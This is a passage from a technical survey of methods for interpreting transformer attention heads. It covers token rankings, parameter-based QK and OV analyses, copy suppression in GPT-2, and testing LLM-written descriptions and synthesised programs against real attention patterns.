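Punctuation is hard to see in a word cloud, where a full stop is a small dot even in the largest font and a newline is invisible. Many programs also delete such tokens. *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (2025) describes word clouds that add up attention over groups of reports, after removing common function words and punctuation-only tokens. This filtering suits a summary of the reports, but not a summary of a head such as the one that helps to close brackets.

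Luger and colleagues studied one head whose pattern a word cloud could miss. In a rhyming text, the second piece of "gleam" attends to the newline after "dream". The head matches the vowel sound at the end of one line with a newline that follows a similar sound. A cloud would leave a blank space where the newline should be. A ranked list could print "newline", but readers would still need an example from the text to infer that the head tracks rhyme.

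### A better display for one head

The evidence favours a ranked list in a single column, with about 20 tokens and a bar for each score. The list makes the order clear, and the bars make scores easier to compare, although they may slow the reader down by a few seconds. Each token also needs its number of occurrences, because a high score can come from very few, and an example, because a token on its own often doesn't show why a head attends to it. No experiment described here tested those two additions on readers.

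The first rows for an invented head might look like this, with the key token in bold and the query token in italics:

| Token | Smoothed lift | Bar | Occurrences (texts) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ␣Paris | 3.0 | ██████ | 4,000 (1,150) | flew to **Paris** and stayed *there* |
| shire | 2.5 | █████ | 900 (410) | in York**shire**, *where* |
| newline | 2.0 | ████ | 31,000 (5,200) | Address: **newline** 12 High *Street* |
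| ␣Jordan | 2.0 | ████ | 620 (75) | **Jordan** scored thirty *points* |

The share of attention that goes to sinks should appear above the table, along with the corpus name and the score formula. The bars should start at zero and use the same scale for every head, so that a head with weak preferences has visibly short bars.

The program should choose each example at random from occurrences that receive close to the token's average attention, because the strongest occurrence may be an exception. Quizzes were such an exception for a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, and they led earlier researchers to label it too narrowly. A link to more examples would help the reader check whether the chosen one is typical.

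From the tokens alone, this head seems to attend to places, and the newline looks like noise. The examples suggest that the newline may be on the list because it comes before an address. In at least one text, "Jordan" is a basketball player, so either the head responds to names more generally or the token's score mixes two different uses. A reader would need more examples to decide between these explanations, but would have no reason to look for them after seeing only a word cloud.

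## Ranking tokens from the model's parameters

The token scores in the previous sections all require running the model on a corpus. A researcher can also rank tokens from a head's parameters alone. This ranking covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens missing from the corpus, and common words don't rank higher just because they occur often in it. However, the ranking only shows how strongly one token could attract attention from another. The attention a token actually gets also depends on its position and on the other tokens in the text.

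### From embeddings to a ranking

In the first layer, a head's query and key vectors come almost directly from the tokens' embeddings. Multiplying the head's query and key matrices together gives a single QK matrix. If we ignore position and normalisation, the score between query token *s* and key token *t* is:

$$S_{st} = e_s\,W_{QK}\,e_t^{\top}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

Here *e<sub>s</sub>* and *e<sub>t</sub>* are the two embeddings. The ranking takes four steps:

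1. Look up the query token's embedding.
2. Multiply it by the QK matrix. The result is a "pattern vector" of the same length as an embedding.
3. Compare the pattern vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.
4. Sort the tokens by how well they match.

For GPT-2 small, this gives 50,257 scores for each query token. To get one list for the whole head, a researcher has to average over query tokens. Because the formula is linear, they can average the query tokens' embeddings, weighted by frequency, and calculate the scores once. But this averages raw scores, and the weight that the softmax gives a score depends on the other tokens in the text.

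Step 3 can use the dot product, as the model does, or cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The two can rank tokens differently. For example, if the pattern vector is (2, 1) and tokens A and B have the embeddings (1, 0.5) and (3, −1), B ranks higher by dot product (5 against 2.5), but A ranks higher by cosine similarity (1 against 0.71). Cosine similarity removes the advantage of long embeddings, which is often sensible because models normalise their vectors before computing attention.

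*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) extended this approach to all of a transformer's parameters. The derivation strictly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but with an exact inverse, the top few tokens represented a vector poorly. The transposed embedding matrix worked better for short lists, and using it gives the formula above. The paper lists readable token pairs for several heads of GPT-2 medium, but Dar et al. chose those heads by hand from 384, so the examples don't show how common readable heads are.

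### Results for BERT and GPT-2

McCormick, in *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, tried the words "couch", "dog", "run" and "happy" on all 48 heads in BERT's first four layers, then tested more words on a few heads. These are some of the results, with layers and heads numbered from zero:

| Layer | Head | Query token | Closest matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | couch | couch, sofa, lagoon, ##ppel |
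| 1 | 1 | couch | three special tokens, then fragments such as ##rricular |
| 0 | 2 | dog | hot, sent, watch, guard |
| 0 | 2 | drive | disk, disc, leaf, flash |
| 0 | 2 | elephant | fan, mac, ##lio, ##ier |

Head 6 in layer 2 seems to match a word with itself and its synonyms. The evidence is thin, though, because the cosine similarities are only 0.23 for "couch" and 0.20 for "sofa", while "lagoon" and "##ppel" both score 0.17. Head 1 in layer 1 has a clearer top-ranked token. The classification token scores 0.55, and the next two special tokens score 0.29 and 0.23. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that early BERT heads often attend to the classification token.

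The matches for head 2 in layer 0 include the first words of "hot dog", "guard dog" and "disk drive". McCormick suggests that the head finds context that clarifies a word's meaning. But the lists for "elephant", "sofa" and "democracy" show no such pattern. With 15 matches per word, a reader looking for compounds will probably find some by chance. Counting compounds across many randomly chosen words would be more convincing.

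In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick applied the method to GPT-2 small using the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run". For "home", heads 1, 5 and 10 in the first layer matched "home" and its variants, head 0 matched baseball words such as "pitchers", and head 8 matched "mortgage" and "investors". Head 7 matched "smart", "nursing", "tiny" and "funeral". McCormick describes these lists as later tokens that would attend to "home". Head 7's list makes more sense as earlier tokens that "home" would attend to, as in "nursing home" and "funeral home".

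McCormick filtered these lists because the closest matches to a vector were often all very common tokens or all very rare ones. The filter hid lists that consisted mostly of such tokens, including head 9's list for "home". It could also hide the list of a head that really does attend to commas or to "the". Even with the filter, few of the patterns across GPT-2's 12 layers were meaningful.

### Separating tokens from positions

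The formula above leaves out position and normalisation, but for GPT-2's first layer it is possible to include both exactly. The vector at each position is the sum of a token embedding *e* and a position embedding *p*. Layer normalisation then divides it by σ, the standard deviation of its numbers. Kamoda and colleagues wrote the attention score between positions *i* and *j*, before the softmax, as:

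$$S_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

The vector *b* comes from the constant that the head adds to every query. The matching constant for keys drops out, because it changes every score in a row by the same amount and the softmax ignores such changes. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms:

| Query side | Key side | What the term does |
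| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Token | Links word pieces in some heads and identical tokens in others |
| Position | Position | Favours nearby tokens, in a wave-like pattern |
| Constant | Position | Favours recent tokens, rising steadily with position |
| Constant | Token | Favours some tokens whatever the query, often rare ones |
| Position | Token | Has little effect |
| Token | Position | Has little effect |

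The token–token term is the parameter-based ranking with normalisation included. When the query token is "Jackson", head 7's top five key tokens are "␣Peter", "␣Jesse", "␣Michael", "Michael" and "Peter", which all form familiar names with "Jackson". When the query token is "yo", the top key token is "Tok".

Kamoda and colleagues also checked, for every query token, whether key tokens with high token–token scores often come just before it in web text. The BERT examples lack this kind of check. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 1 averaged 0.40. Head 1 scores low because it matches tokens with themselves, and words rarely occur twice in a row.

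The term that combines the constant with the key token gives each token one number that doesn't depend on the query. This makes it the closest parameter-based equivalent to a list of a head's top key tokens. Recent models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 don't add these constants, so they lack this term.

Normalisation can change a ranking. Dar and colleagues ignored it because it changes a vector's length but not its direction. Ignoring it for the query doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing a whole row of scores by one number keeps their order. But each key token's score is divided by its own σ. If two key tokens have scores of 12 and 10 before division, and σ is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, the scores become 6 and 10 and the order reverses. In GPT-2, the first position has an unusually large σ and a negative score before division. Dividing by σ brings that score close to zero,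 above the more negative scores of other positions, which helps to make the first token an attention sink.

A token's position can matter more than which token it is. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* splits the QK matrix in a similar way.

According to the 2023 paper, heads attend to neighbouring tokens mainly because of the position–position part, and to identical tokens, or the tokens after them, because of the part that compares content. For a previous-token head, a ranking by embeddings would still sort the whole vocabulary, but the order would give almost no information about what the head does.

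Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. The score for a pair of tokens changes with the distance between them, so a head has a different table for every distance. The separation into six terms relies on GPT-2 adding a position embedding to each token.

### Why embeddings stop working in later layers

After the first layer, the vector at a position also contains whatever earlier layers have added. McCormick followed the final "the" in "The cat sat on the" through GPT-2 and compared its vector with the vocabulary after each layer. After one layer, the closest tokens were "same", "latter" and "first". After eight, the closest was "floor", which the model went on to predict. A ranking for a late head that starts from the embedding of "the" therefore uses a different vector from the one the head receives.

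Running a text provides the query token's actual vector, but the key tokens' vectors have changed too, so the vocabulary's embeddings may no longer resemble anything the head could attend to. McCormick used the actual vector for the last word of "While formerly a Democrat, in next year's election, the senator intends to". For head 7 in layer 10, the matches included "proposed", "President" and "government", with similarities of about 0.15, but for many other heads they were garbled fragments.

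In the baseball sentence, for example, head 8 in layer 9 had a pattern vector for "baseball" whose closest tokens looked like noise, yet the attention to that word looked meaningful. McCormick took this as evidence that the head matches information that doesn't correspond to vocabulary tokens.

### What a head writes

The OV circuit can also be turned into a table of token pairs. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, call their version of this method MAPS:

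$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

*E* contains the input embeddings, and *U* is the matrix that converts the model's final vector into scores for the next token. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" shows how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it reads from "France".

This table describes what a head outputs for a token, not where the head attends. A high entry for "France" and "Paris" doesn't mean "France" attends to "Paris", or that any token attends to "France". If the head attends to countries, a ranking by attention would list "France" and "Egypt", while MAPS would link them to "Paris" and "Cairo".

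To test a head for a relation *R*, such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva collected a set *D<sub>R</sub>* of token pairs and calculated the share for which the right answer is among the *k* highest entries in its row:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\left[t\in\text{top}_k(M_s)\right]$$

For most relations, *k* was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counted as implementing a relation if its score reached 15%. The study covered 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, and two sizes each of Pythia and Llama 3.1.

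They first checked the scores against the heads' outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 with normal attention, so some heads may do something different in context.

They then removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and measured how often the model still answered correctly. These are results for Pythia 12B:

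| Relation | All heads | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads left accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged, at 0.90 compared with 0.89. Removing the comparative heads had a less selective effect, lowering accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. The Llama models often had smaller drops. The experiment removed up to 150 heads at once in most models, so it shows that the group matters but not what each head contributes.

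MAPS can also rank tokens without a predefined relation. It divides the length of each token's embedding after the OV matrix is applied by its length before, takes the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, and lists the five strongest outputs for each. In GPT-2 XL, these pairs had almost no overlap with the highest entries in the whole table, so the choice of ranking matters as much here as it does for attention. GPT-4o found a pattern in the lists for 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In a human study, its judgement of whether there was a pattern was correct in 80% of cases. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists only one other study that automatically describes attention heads.

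Unlike rankings based on the QK matrix, MAPS works best in the middle and upper layers, where GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads, compared with 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers compute information that output tokens can't express. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports a similar trend in GPT-2 small, using the tokens that best fit the directions a head can write to. This gave personal pronouns for head 4 in layer 9 and many political words for head 6 in layer 10. A check on web text gave no meaningful answer about whether the second head makes political words more likely.

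GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, but Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3 don't. McCormick was unsure whether comparisons with the vocabulary could work in models with separate embeddings. They can work for the OV circuit, since MAPS uses input embeddings on one side and output embeddings on the other, and its tests included Llama 3.1. Choosing between the two sets is harder for the QK circuit in a middle layer, because the vectors may resemble neither.

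### Feature pairs in Gemma 2

If embeddings no longer describe the vectors in a middle layer, tokens can be replaced with features, which are directions in a model's activity that each stand for a recognisable property of the text. This was done in an informal experiment on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, with about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind had extracted from the model. Each feature's direction replaces an embedding in the formula, which then gives a table of how strongly each query feature matches each key feature.

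Many of the strongest pairs in head 7 matched a feature with itself, such as legal terms with legal terms, which is plausible but not very informative. In head 0, one feature for numerical patterns in lists was the query in 14 of the 31 strongest pairs, including a pair with a feature for surfaces. The researcher suspected that some features recur because the normalisation weights amplify them. The OV tables were generally easier to interpret, although some of their pairs also seemed nonsensical.

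The researcher blamed several problems. Many of the AI-written feature labels were poor, and some features mixed several meanings. The calculation also left out the feedforward network and rotary position encoding, yet a separate check suggested that head 0 mostly attends to the previous token, which no list of feature pairs would show.

A table built only from parameters also includes pairs of features that never occur in the same text. Attributing attention to the features active in a real text, which a later section covers, avoids this. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead split the space shared by queries and keys into a small number of interpretable parts. In large language models, they found parts for categories of meaning and for binding (keeping track of which items belong together). They could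 then attribute attention scores to those parts without searching through millions of feature pairs.

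## Turning token evidence into descriptions and programs

People still have to interpret a token ranking, and a large model has too many heads for them to do this one by one. Researchers therefore give the evidence to a language model and ask it to describe each head. A good description predicts where the head will attend in new texts. Researchers should test these predictions, because many descriptions sound plausible but predict very little.

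### Asking for "attends to X from Y"

OpenAI wrote an attention-head explainer for *Transformer Debugger*, a tool for investigating why a small language model behaves as it does on a given prompt. The explainer gives short extracts to a language model, with one strong token pair marked in each. The key token is in double asterisks and the query token is in double square brackets. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 small, a pair's strength is the size of the head's output for that pair, so attention sinks with short value vectors should rank low.

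The instructions call for one sentence in a fixed form, saying that the head attends to one kind of token from another. In the worked examples from GPT-2 XL, one head attends to "golf" from golf-related tokens, and another attends to male-related tokens from paired female-related ones. Unlike a list of top tokens, a sentence in this form describes both the key token and the query token, and it can be proved wrong by testing it on new text.

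The website Neuronpedia runs the explainer for its users, and its *oai_attention-head* page shows 20 recent descriptions. For the text "I love my iPhone more than my Android", GPT-4o's description was that the component attends to "iPhone" from "Android". It restates a single example and gives no prediction for texts that don't mention phones.

Eleven of the 20 descriptions mention the start of a text or sentence. In four of them, the start of the text attends to later words, which is impossible in a causal model such as Gemma 2B. The entries describe features, not whole heads, and 17 of them are features of the residual stream, which don't attend to anything. The language model still described these in terms of attention because its prompt called for a sentence about attention.

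Language models can also describe the same feature differently. GPT-3.5 described one feature as attending to sovereign credit ratings and didn't mention a query token, while GPT-4o described it as attending from ratings to the organisations that issue them. Other descriptions are too vague to test. Another Neuronpedia entry describes coverage-related tokens as receiving attention from tokens that "indicate contexts or quantities", but almost any word could be said to indicate a context.

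### Two descriptions of one head

GPT-3.5's description of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is plausible but far from what the head does. AttentionData, a hackathon tool that ranks tokens by multiples of the row average, gave GPT-3.5 a prompt based on 20 samples of the head's attention. GPT-3.5 answered that the head focuses on proper nouns, on words for actions and events, and on the beginnings and ends of sentences, and concluded that it prioritises "information-carrying tokens".

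That description would fit many heads. Names, verbs and sentence boundaries make up much of any text, and the answer doesn't specify when the head would attend to one rather than another.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied the same head in detail. Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of GPT-2 predict that the next word is "love", which has just occurred. At "and", head 7 attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. They call this copy suppression, and it has three steps:

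1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the probability that the token comes next.

These are some of their examples from web text:

| Text so far | Key token that the head suppresses | Actual next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess | Adobe | passwords |
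| tourist area in Beijing. A university in | Beijing | Northeastern |
| successfully stopped cocaine and | cocaine | alcohol |

McDougall and colleagues measured how common the behaviour was among the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. They counted a case as copy suppression if the repeated token was among the model's ten most confident predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. In a sample of these cases, 80% met all three conditions.

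The head's parameters support the same account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most.

An ordinary parameter-based ranking would be misleading here because the head attends to the token that GPT-2 expects next rather than the token it has just read. McDougall and colleagues tested the QK circuit by using a vector for the token the model is about to predict as the query, in place of the current token's embedding. The best-matching key token was the predicted token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. Tokens matched themselves much less reliably when the query was the current token.

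Earlier researchers had studied this head in a narrower setting. Their test sentences introduced two people, such as John and Mary, and stopped just before the name of the person Mary gave something to. The head lowered the probability of the correct answer, "John", so it seemed to make the model's predictions worse. Copy suppression explains this behaviour. Other heads predict "John" by copying it from earlier in the sentence, and head 7 suppresses copied predictions whether they are right or wrong. This reduces the model's overall error on ordinary text.

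Some evidence comes from other models. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker cases in Pythia. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study of how models handle facts that conflict with the prompt, also suggests that heads promoting factual answers work through general copy suppression.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

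They restricted the OV circuit to the part of each key token's output that lowers the score of that same token. They restricted the QK circuit to the 5% of key tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the output from all other key tokens with its average.

They then compared the model's predictions with those of the original, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The share explained is:

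$$\text{Effect explained} = 1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

The numerator is the average divergence with the restricted head, and the denominator is the average divergence when the head's direct effect on the output is replaced with its average. For example, if this ablation gives a divergence of 0.100 and the restricted head gives 0.023, it preserves 77% of the effect.

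Restricting only the OV circuit preserved 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only the QK circuit preserved 95.2%. With both restrictions, the share rose to 88.1% among the 1% of predictions for which the head mattered most.

The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, although most of its effect on prediction error is direct. The restricted head also uses the original attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so the test doesn't show that copy suppression predicts how strongly the head attends to them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much. When they also restricted the query vectors to the model's predictions, the result was worse, so the queries must contain other information that matters.

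### Why a token list could not reveal it

The three key tokens in the table name a software company, a city and a drug. They have no meaning in common, and almost any other word could take their place. A token score would average each word's attention over all its occurrences, including the many where GPT-2 didn't predict that the word would come next. "Love" would get a middling score that reflects how often the model predicts it will be repeated.

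Listing token pairs wouldn't help much either. The query tokens in the table are "guess", "in" and "and", which have no special connection with "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine". The model's current prediction, which is not in the text, connects each pair.

A list of attended tokens also can't show that the head lowers their probability, because that depends on the OV circuit.

GPT-3.5's mention of proper nouns may still partly reflect the head's real behaviour, since names often recur in a text and a model will often predict them again. A summary could show the pattern by adding two columns beside each token pair, one for the model's top predictions before the head acts and one for the tokens whose scores the head lowers most. Even three examples would then suggest copy suppression.

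### Testing a description on new text

OpenAI's explainer comes with a scoring program. It takes a head's five strongest token pairs and five random pairs whose strength is less than a tenth of the maximum. A language model reads the description and one pair at a time, and estimates the probability that the pair is strong. The score is the share of the 25 possible comparisons in which a strong pair gets a higher probability than a weak one, so guessing gives about 0.5.

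A vague description can easily pass this test. Random pairs will often consist of words such as "the" and "of". If the strong pairs mostly have content words as key tokens, a language model could tell the strong and random pairs apart using GPT-3.5's phrase about information-carrying tokens, without any description of copy suppression.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used a harder comparison. They chose neurons in the feedforward network that promote a particular next word and, for each one, collected 20 prompts that strongly activated it. They found heads that helped activate the neuron on some of those prompts but not others.

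GPT-4 saw prompts where a head was active and prompts where it was inactive, and described the difference. For example, one head was active before the second "as" in "as early as" and "as high as", but not before the "as" in "such as". GPT-4 described the active phrases as indicating an approximate time, a range or a comparison. It then received only the description and ten new prompts, and predicted whether the head would be active on each one. Vague descriptions are less useful here because the active and inactive prompts are followed by the same word.

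Average scores ranged from 0.574 to 0.650 across five models, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5 and 1 is perfect. For GPT-2 Large, the average was 0.575, compared with 0.558 when Neo and colleagues used random neurons instead of those tied to a particular word. Some descriptions predicted their heads well, but a typical one was only slightly better than guessing.

GPT-4 did worst on heads that responded to repeated phrases, as induction heads do. In one case, every active prompt repeated an earlier phrase, such as "How many minutes are there". GPT-4 answered that the prompts had "a more complex context or multiple ideas and events". Neo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is better at noticing a meaning or phrase that several prompts share. Here each prompt repeats a different phrase, and the prompts are similar in how their parts relate to each other. Head 7 would be difficult to describe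 for much the same reason.

A stricter test is to predict a whole row of the attention matrix, which covers both the tokens the head attends to and those it ignores. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model a description, a text and a marked query token. The model must assign each token a whole number from 0 to 10. In the prompt's example, the head attends from a vowel to itself and earlier vowels. If the text is "a b c d e" and the query token is "e", the right answer is 10 for "a" and "e" and 0 for the rest.

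Luger and colleagues wanted a written description for a similar purpose. They suspected that the head involved in multiple-choice questions had a single general function, but without a precise description to check against every example, they could only observe that the examples they had seen fitted a loose pattern.

Even a precise description can be slightly wrong. One behaviour of another Claude Haiku 3.5 head involves years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit. In 1776, for example, the head attends from "776" back to "1", and from the examples it appeared to do this for every year in the range. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The obvious description is wrong for 13 of the 1,000 years, and reading more examples might never have revealed the error.

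### Writing a program for each head

A program is easier to test than a written description because a computer can run it on any text and compare its output with the head's real attention matrix. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs for all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

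They ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and kept the largest 2.5% of each head's attention weights. The prompt was about 4,000 tokens long and listed token pairs with their positions and weights, grouped from high weight to low. In the prompt for one GPT-2 head, nearly all the pairs link a word to itself, such as "everywhere" to "everywhere" with a weight of 1.000.

Hayes and colleagues asked the language model for a function that takes a sentence and returns a full attention matrix. Each row had to sum to 1, and in a causal model no token could attend to a later one. The programs could use standard tools for analysing grammar. After scoring the first version, they showed the language model the texts on which that version had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version scored higher on separate texts. Producing the whole set, mostly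 with Claude Sonnet 4, cost about $150.

To score a program, they compared its matrix *Â* with the real matrix *A*, using a measure called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

For each cell, the numerator takes the smaller of the two weights and the denominator takes the larger. The result is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if no cell has a nonzero weight in both.

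Suppose a program always attends to the first token in the "Ann fed her cat" example. If we compare its weights with the head's in each cell of the matrix, the smaller weights add up to 2.70 (1.00 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.20) and the larger ones add up to 5.30. The overlap is 2.70 / 5.30, or 51%. A better program, which makes "cat" attend to "fed" instead, gets 63%.

### Programs written for other heads

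Hayes and colleagues report average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%. They found BERT's heads harder to match, which they attribute to its bidirectional attention.

These averages don't come from the programs written for each head. Hayes and colleagues tried the whole library of programs on every head and kept the best match. The appendix shows how much difference this made:

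| Model | Heads best matched by another head's program | Average overlap, own program | Average overlap, best program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 95.8% | 46% | 61% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 99.9% | 28% | 67% |

When a language model was shown a TinyLlama head's attention, the program it wrote usually predicted that attention poorly, while a program based on a different head did much better. The search clearly succeeded in finding good predictions, but it is much weaker evidence that a language model can look at a head's strongest weights and explain them.

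One likely reason is that the strongest 2.5% of weights are unrepresentative. A program could reproduce all of them and still be wrong about the other rows. A simple program that describes the head's usual behaviour would then score higher, even if its author had never seen the head.

### Why first-token heads are easy to match

Many heads usually attend to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Programs that attend mainly to that token best match many of GPT-2's heads, and a few recurring programs dominate in Llama-3B.

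The overlap formula rewards this. Because every row sums to 1 in both matrices, a program that always picks the first token has an overlap that depends only on *s*, the share of attention that the token really receives:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

| First token's share of attention | Overlap for a program that always picks it |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 96% |

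For a head that gives 90% of its attention to the first token, the program gets an overlap of 82% without predicting where the rest goes. But the other 10% may be the only part that shows what the head does when it is active. A program with an overlap of 79% could therefore describe its head in detail or only trivially.

Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with three baselines: attention to a random token in each row, attention to one random column, and evenly spread attention. The best programs easily beat all three, but none of them always attends to the first token. Comparing each program with a baseline that does would show how much the program adds. Hayes and colleagues caution that programs in the same category can behave differently on other tokens, and that many high-scoring programs are not very complex.

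### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs by running the models with some of the real attention matrices replaced by the programs' output, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They left the rest of each head unchanged, including its value vectors, so the test checks how well a program captures where a head attends, but not what the head copies.

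They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16%. They compared this with two other changes:

- **Deletion:** They set the head's output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this was worse than using the programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.
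- **Wrong-category programs:** They gave each head a random program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% once 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced.

Attention sinks probably explain why giving a head a wrong program is so much worse than deleting the head. Deleting a head that attends to a sink changes little, but a wrong program makes the head attend to ordinary tokens, so it adds unwanted information at every position.

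The comparison with wrong-category programs therefore shows that attending to the wrong place is harmful, but a program can do well in it just by keeping an inactive head inactive. Comparison with deletion is more informative. Hayes and colleagues interpret the TinyLlama result in the same way. They say that the first heads replaced were mostly sinks that the model could almost do without, and that the programs' advantage came from the heads replaced later.

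They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations and cause and effect. Replacing up to 30 to 40% of heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy, and they conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the same heads gave nearly identical results until about half were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. For those two models, the results mostly show that the heads were unnecessary for the task. Each test used only 200 questions, so a drop of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

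The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because replacing heads with programs increased perplexity less than deleting them did. Programs with higher overlap also tended to cause smaller increases, so the overlap score helps predict whether a program can stand in for a head.

Head 7 in layer 10 would be difficult for this method because its attention depends on what GPT-2 is about to predict, and the programs receive only the text. A short program that attends to words likely to be repeated might get a reasonable score. But predicting when the head attends to "love" and when it doesn't would require working out which word GPT-2 is about to predict, and that would take something close to a language model.

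## Why a token ranking can miss what a head does

A token score groups attention by the identity of the key token, so it can only show that a head favours particular tokens. Many heads instead follow rules about position, repetition or the relation between two tokens. A short proof shows that, for the simplest of these rules, the ranking carries almost no information about the head.

### A proof for heads that follow position

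In a perfect previous-token head, every query token gives all its attention to the token just before it. The token at position *j* therefore receives exactly 1 unit, from position *j* + 1. The first token has no predecessor, so it attends to itself and ends up with 2 units, while the last token has no successor and receives nothing. Over a whole corpus, the total for vocabulary token *t* is:

$$\text{Total}(t) = n_t + f_t - l_t$$

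Here *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of times the token occurs, *f<sub>t</sub>* is the number of texts it opens and *l<sub>t</sub>* is the number of texts it ends. Apart from these boundary terms, the total is the token's count, and its lift is 1. Ranking by total therefore gives a word-frequency list, and ranking by lift leaves all the tokens in the corpus tied.

A head that looks two tokens back produces the same summary. If its first two query tokens both attend to the first token, that token gets 3 units and the last two tokens get none. Every other token gets exactly 1. For "Ann fed her cat", the totals are:

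| Key token | Previous-token head | Head that looks two back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 2 | 3 |
| fed | 1 | 1 |
| her | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 |

Boundary effects dominate in such a short text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 998 tokens receive exactly 1 unit of attention from the first head, and 997 do from the second.

Smoothing doesn't help, because it turns *n<sub>t</sub>*/*n<sub>t</sub>* into (*n<sub>t</sub>* + *k*)/(*n<sub>t</sub>* + *k*), which is still 1. The boundary terms therefore decide the ranking's order. A name that occurs once in the corpus, as the opening word of a text, has a lift of 2 for the previous-token head and 3 for the other head, so the top of an unsmoothed list would consist of rare words that open texts.

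The argument works for any fixed distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that with rotary position encoding, a suitable key vector can make a query's attention peak at any chosen distance. They also found heads in Gemma 7B with purely positional patterns, including a previous-token head in the first layer and a head in the last layer where each token attends to itself. If each token attended only to itself, every token would have a lift of exactly 1, with no boundary terms.

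### Previous-token heads in trained models

Most trained heads follow a single pattern less strictly, which can make a ranking more misleading. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model's clearest previous-token head gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Some of the rest goes to punctuation, brackets and newlines, through a separate part of the key matrix that matters on 16% of tokens.

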